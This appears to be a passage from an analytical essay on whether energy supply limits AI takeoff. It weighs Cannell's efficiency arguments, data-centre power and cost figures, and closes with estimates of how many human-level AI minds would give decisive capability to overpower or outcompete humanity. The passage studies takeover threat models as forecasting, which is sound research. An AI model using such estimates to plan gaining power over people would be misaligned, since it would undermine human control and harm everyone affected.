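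Companies achieved it in little over three years. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the site has computing power equal to 1.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, draws 946 megawatts and cost $35.8 billion. The obstacle was much smaller than Cannell suggested, though he was right that nobody could do this quickly. Epoch AI also finds that the record computing capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for power has doubled every ten months, so about 70% of the growth in capacity, measured in doublings, has come from using more power and about 30% from more computation per watt. If the brain is near the efficiency limit, only the gains in computation per watt would be at risk.

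Energy is also a small part of what a machine worker costs. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, Colossus 2's computers would use about $830 million of electricity a year. Spreading the $35.8 billion over five years adds $7.2 billion a year, so electricity is about a tenth of the total. At that rate, a brain-equivalent that needed 1 kilowatt would cost about $8,500 a year, including electricity. One that needed 100 kilowatts would cost about $850,000 a year, too much for most jobs, but electricity would still be about a tenth of the cost.

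Money would limit the building of data centres before energy did. At Colossus 2's cost per gigawatt, building enough data centres to use the world's present electricity supply would cost more than $110 trillion. Quartz (2026) reports that the four largest cloud companies were expected to spend $600 billion to $700 billion on all their capital projects in 2026. At that rate, they would take well over a century to spend $110 trillion.

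Cannell agreed that energy isn't a tight constraint on the first human-level machines. His main reply was that energy does tightly constrain a superintelligence. He argued that a system that can clearly overpower humanity must out-think it, which takes computation and therefore energy. He assumed that doing the work of one brain takes 10 GPUs and 10 kilowatts. Matching 10 billion brains would then take 100 billion GPUs and 100 terawatts, five times what humanity uses. He also expected energy to become a larger share of costs as chips stopped improving in other ways.

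Cannell also replied to critics who said, in the discussion of *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, that people or AI systems could simply make more GPUs. He answered that this takes years and a great deal of money, which fits his prediction of fast but fairly smooth progress. He was arguing against a scenario in which one AI system improves itself enormously within days or weeks.

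That scenario depends mostly on software, though. A program that rewrites its own code doesn't change the efficiency of the chips it runs on, as habryka pointed out, so the brain's distance from a thermodynamic limit is little evidence of how far the program could get. Another critic thought Cannell's argument about software was much weaker than his argument about hardware, because it relied heavily on how few steps human vision takes. Cannell conceded that it was "softer and less quantitative", but said he had correctly predicted the success of larger neural networks.

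Cannell's efficiency argument is good evidence against a sudden takeoff in which AI quickly designs conventional chips a million times better than the brain. It is weak evidence against a takeoff through software, and hardly any evidence against AI far surpassing humans over ten or twenty years. Cannell expects AI systems to become much smarter than humans, mainly by running faster on much more power.

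### More copies, more speed or better thinking

All these calculations count brain-equivalents, but a gigawatt that runs a million of them can be used in different ways.

The simplest way to use more power is to run more copies of a model. Doubling the power allows twice as many copies, with no further training. Copies help most when the work divides into parts, such as reading a million documents or trying a million approaches to a proof, and less when each step depends on the one before or when all the copies make the same mistake. Stiefel and Coggan acknowledge that ten people working together don't produce ten times the output of one. Copies might coordinate better than people, since they share the same knowledge and can exchange text very quickly, but they would bring fewer points of view.

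Running fewer minds at a proportionally higher speed takes about the same amount of arithmetic. A gigawatt that could run a million minds at human speed could in principle run a thousand of them a thousand times faster. In practice, the chips would have to fetch each mind's parameters from memory a thousand times as often, and memory access already limits their speed. Cannell points out that GPT-4 trained on the equivalent of over 100 human lifetimes of text in about three months, roughly 10,000 times human speed. But training can process many pieces of text at once, whereas a running model has to finish one word before it starts the next. Faster thinking also doesn't speed up drug trials or factory construction.

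People usually use "superintelligence" to mean better thinking, and the energy it requires is the hardest to estimate. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* noted that no number of average people can replace an expert on some important tasks. Letting a model reason for longer can improve its answers, but Kelly and colleagues found that it helped one model far more on mathematics than on visual questions.

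Energy supply limits one way of getting beyond the human level, which is simply enlarging today's kind of model. A larger model may think better, but it takes more compute to train. Another commenter supposed that training a human-level model takes 10^28 FLOP. Under the usual scaling rules, the amount of training data should grow in proportion to the model's size, so a model 10,000 times larger needs 10^8 times the training compute, or 10^36 FLOP. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, that would take as much energy as humanity consumes in about 1,600 years. Running 10,000 copies of the original model would take only 10 megawatts.

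Better thinking does not necessarily require much more energy. The human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and if tripling it again brought a comparable gain in ability, the larger brain would use about 60 watts instead of 20. Differences in ability between people with similar-sized brains require no extra power. But elephants have larger brains than people and have not developed science, so ability does not increase at a fixed rate with brain size, and nobody has a reliable formula for predicting it from power use.

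### How many minds would be decisive

That human-level thinking takes little energy is therefore only weak evidence that decisive capability, meaning enough to overpower or outcompete the rest of humanity, would too. One human-level mind gives its owner about as much advantage as one more employee. The energy needed for a decisive advantage depends on how many such minds it takes, or how much better than human they need to be, and neither can be inferred from the energy one brain uses.

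Cannell's figure of 10 billion brains assumed a superintelligence has to match all of civilisation. Habryka thought 10 million would probably be enough, and perhaps far fewer, because people coordinate so badly. Another commenter added that most people spend most of their time on things like driving, stacking shelves or relaxing, and very few work on anything like designing chips. At 1 kilowatt each, 10 billion brain-equivalents would need 10 terawatts, about three times the world's electricity supply. Ten million would need 10 gigawatts, which according to Quartz is the target for OpenAI's Stargate programme alone.

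The smaller number seems more plausible for out-thinking people in a particular field. A million expert-level systems working on one problem would outnumber the human experts in almost any area of research. Taking over the world's factories, armies or governments would also require control of physical things, which thinking alone doesn't provide. The number needed also depends on how many machines others have. A company with 10 million brain-equivalents would have a huge advantage over a world that had none, but a much smaller one over rivals with 10 million each.
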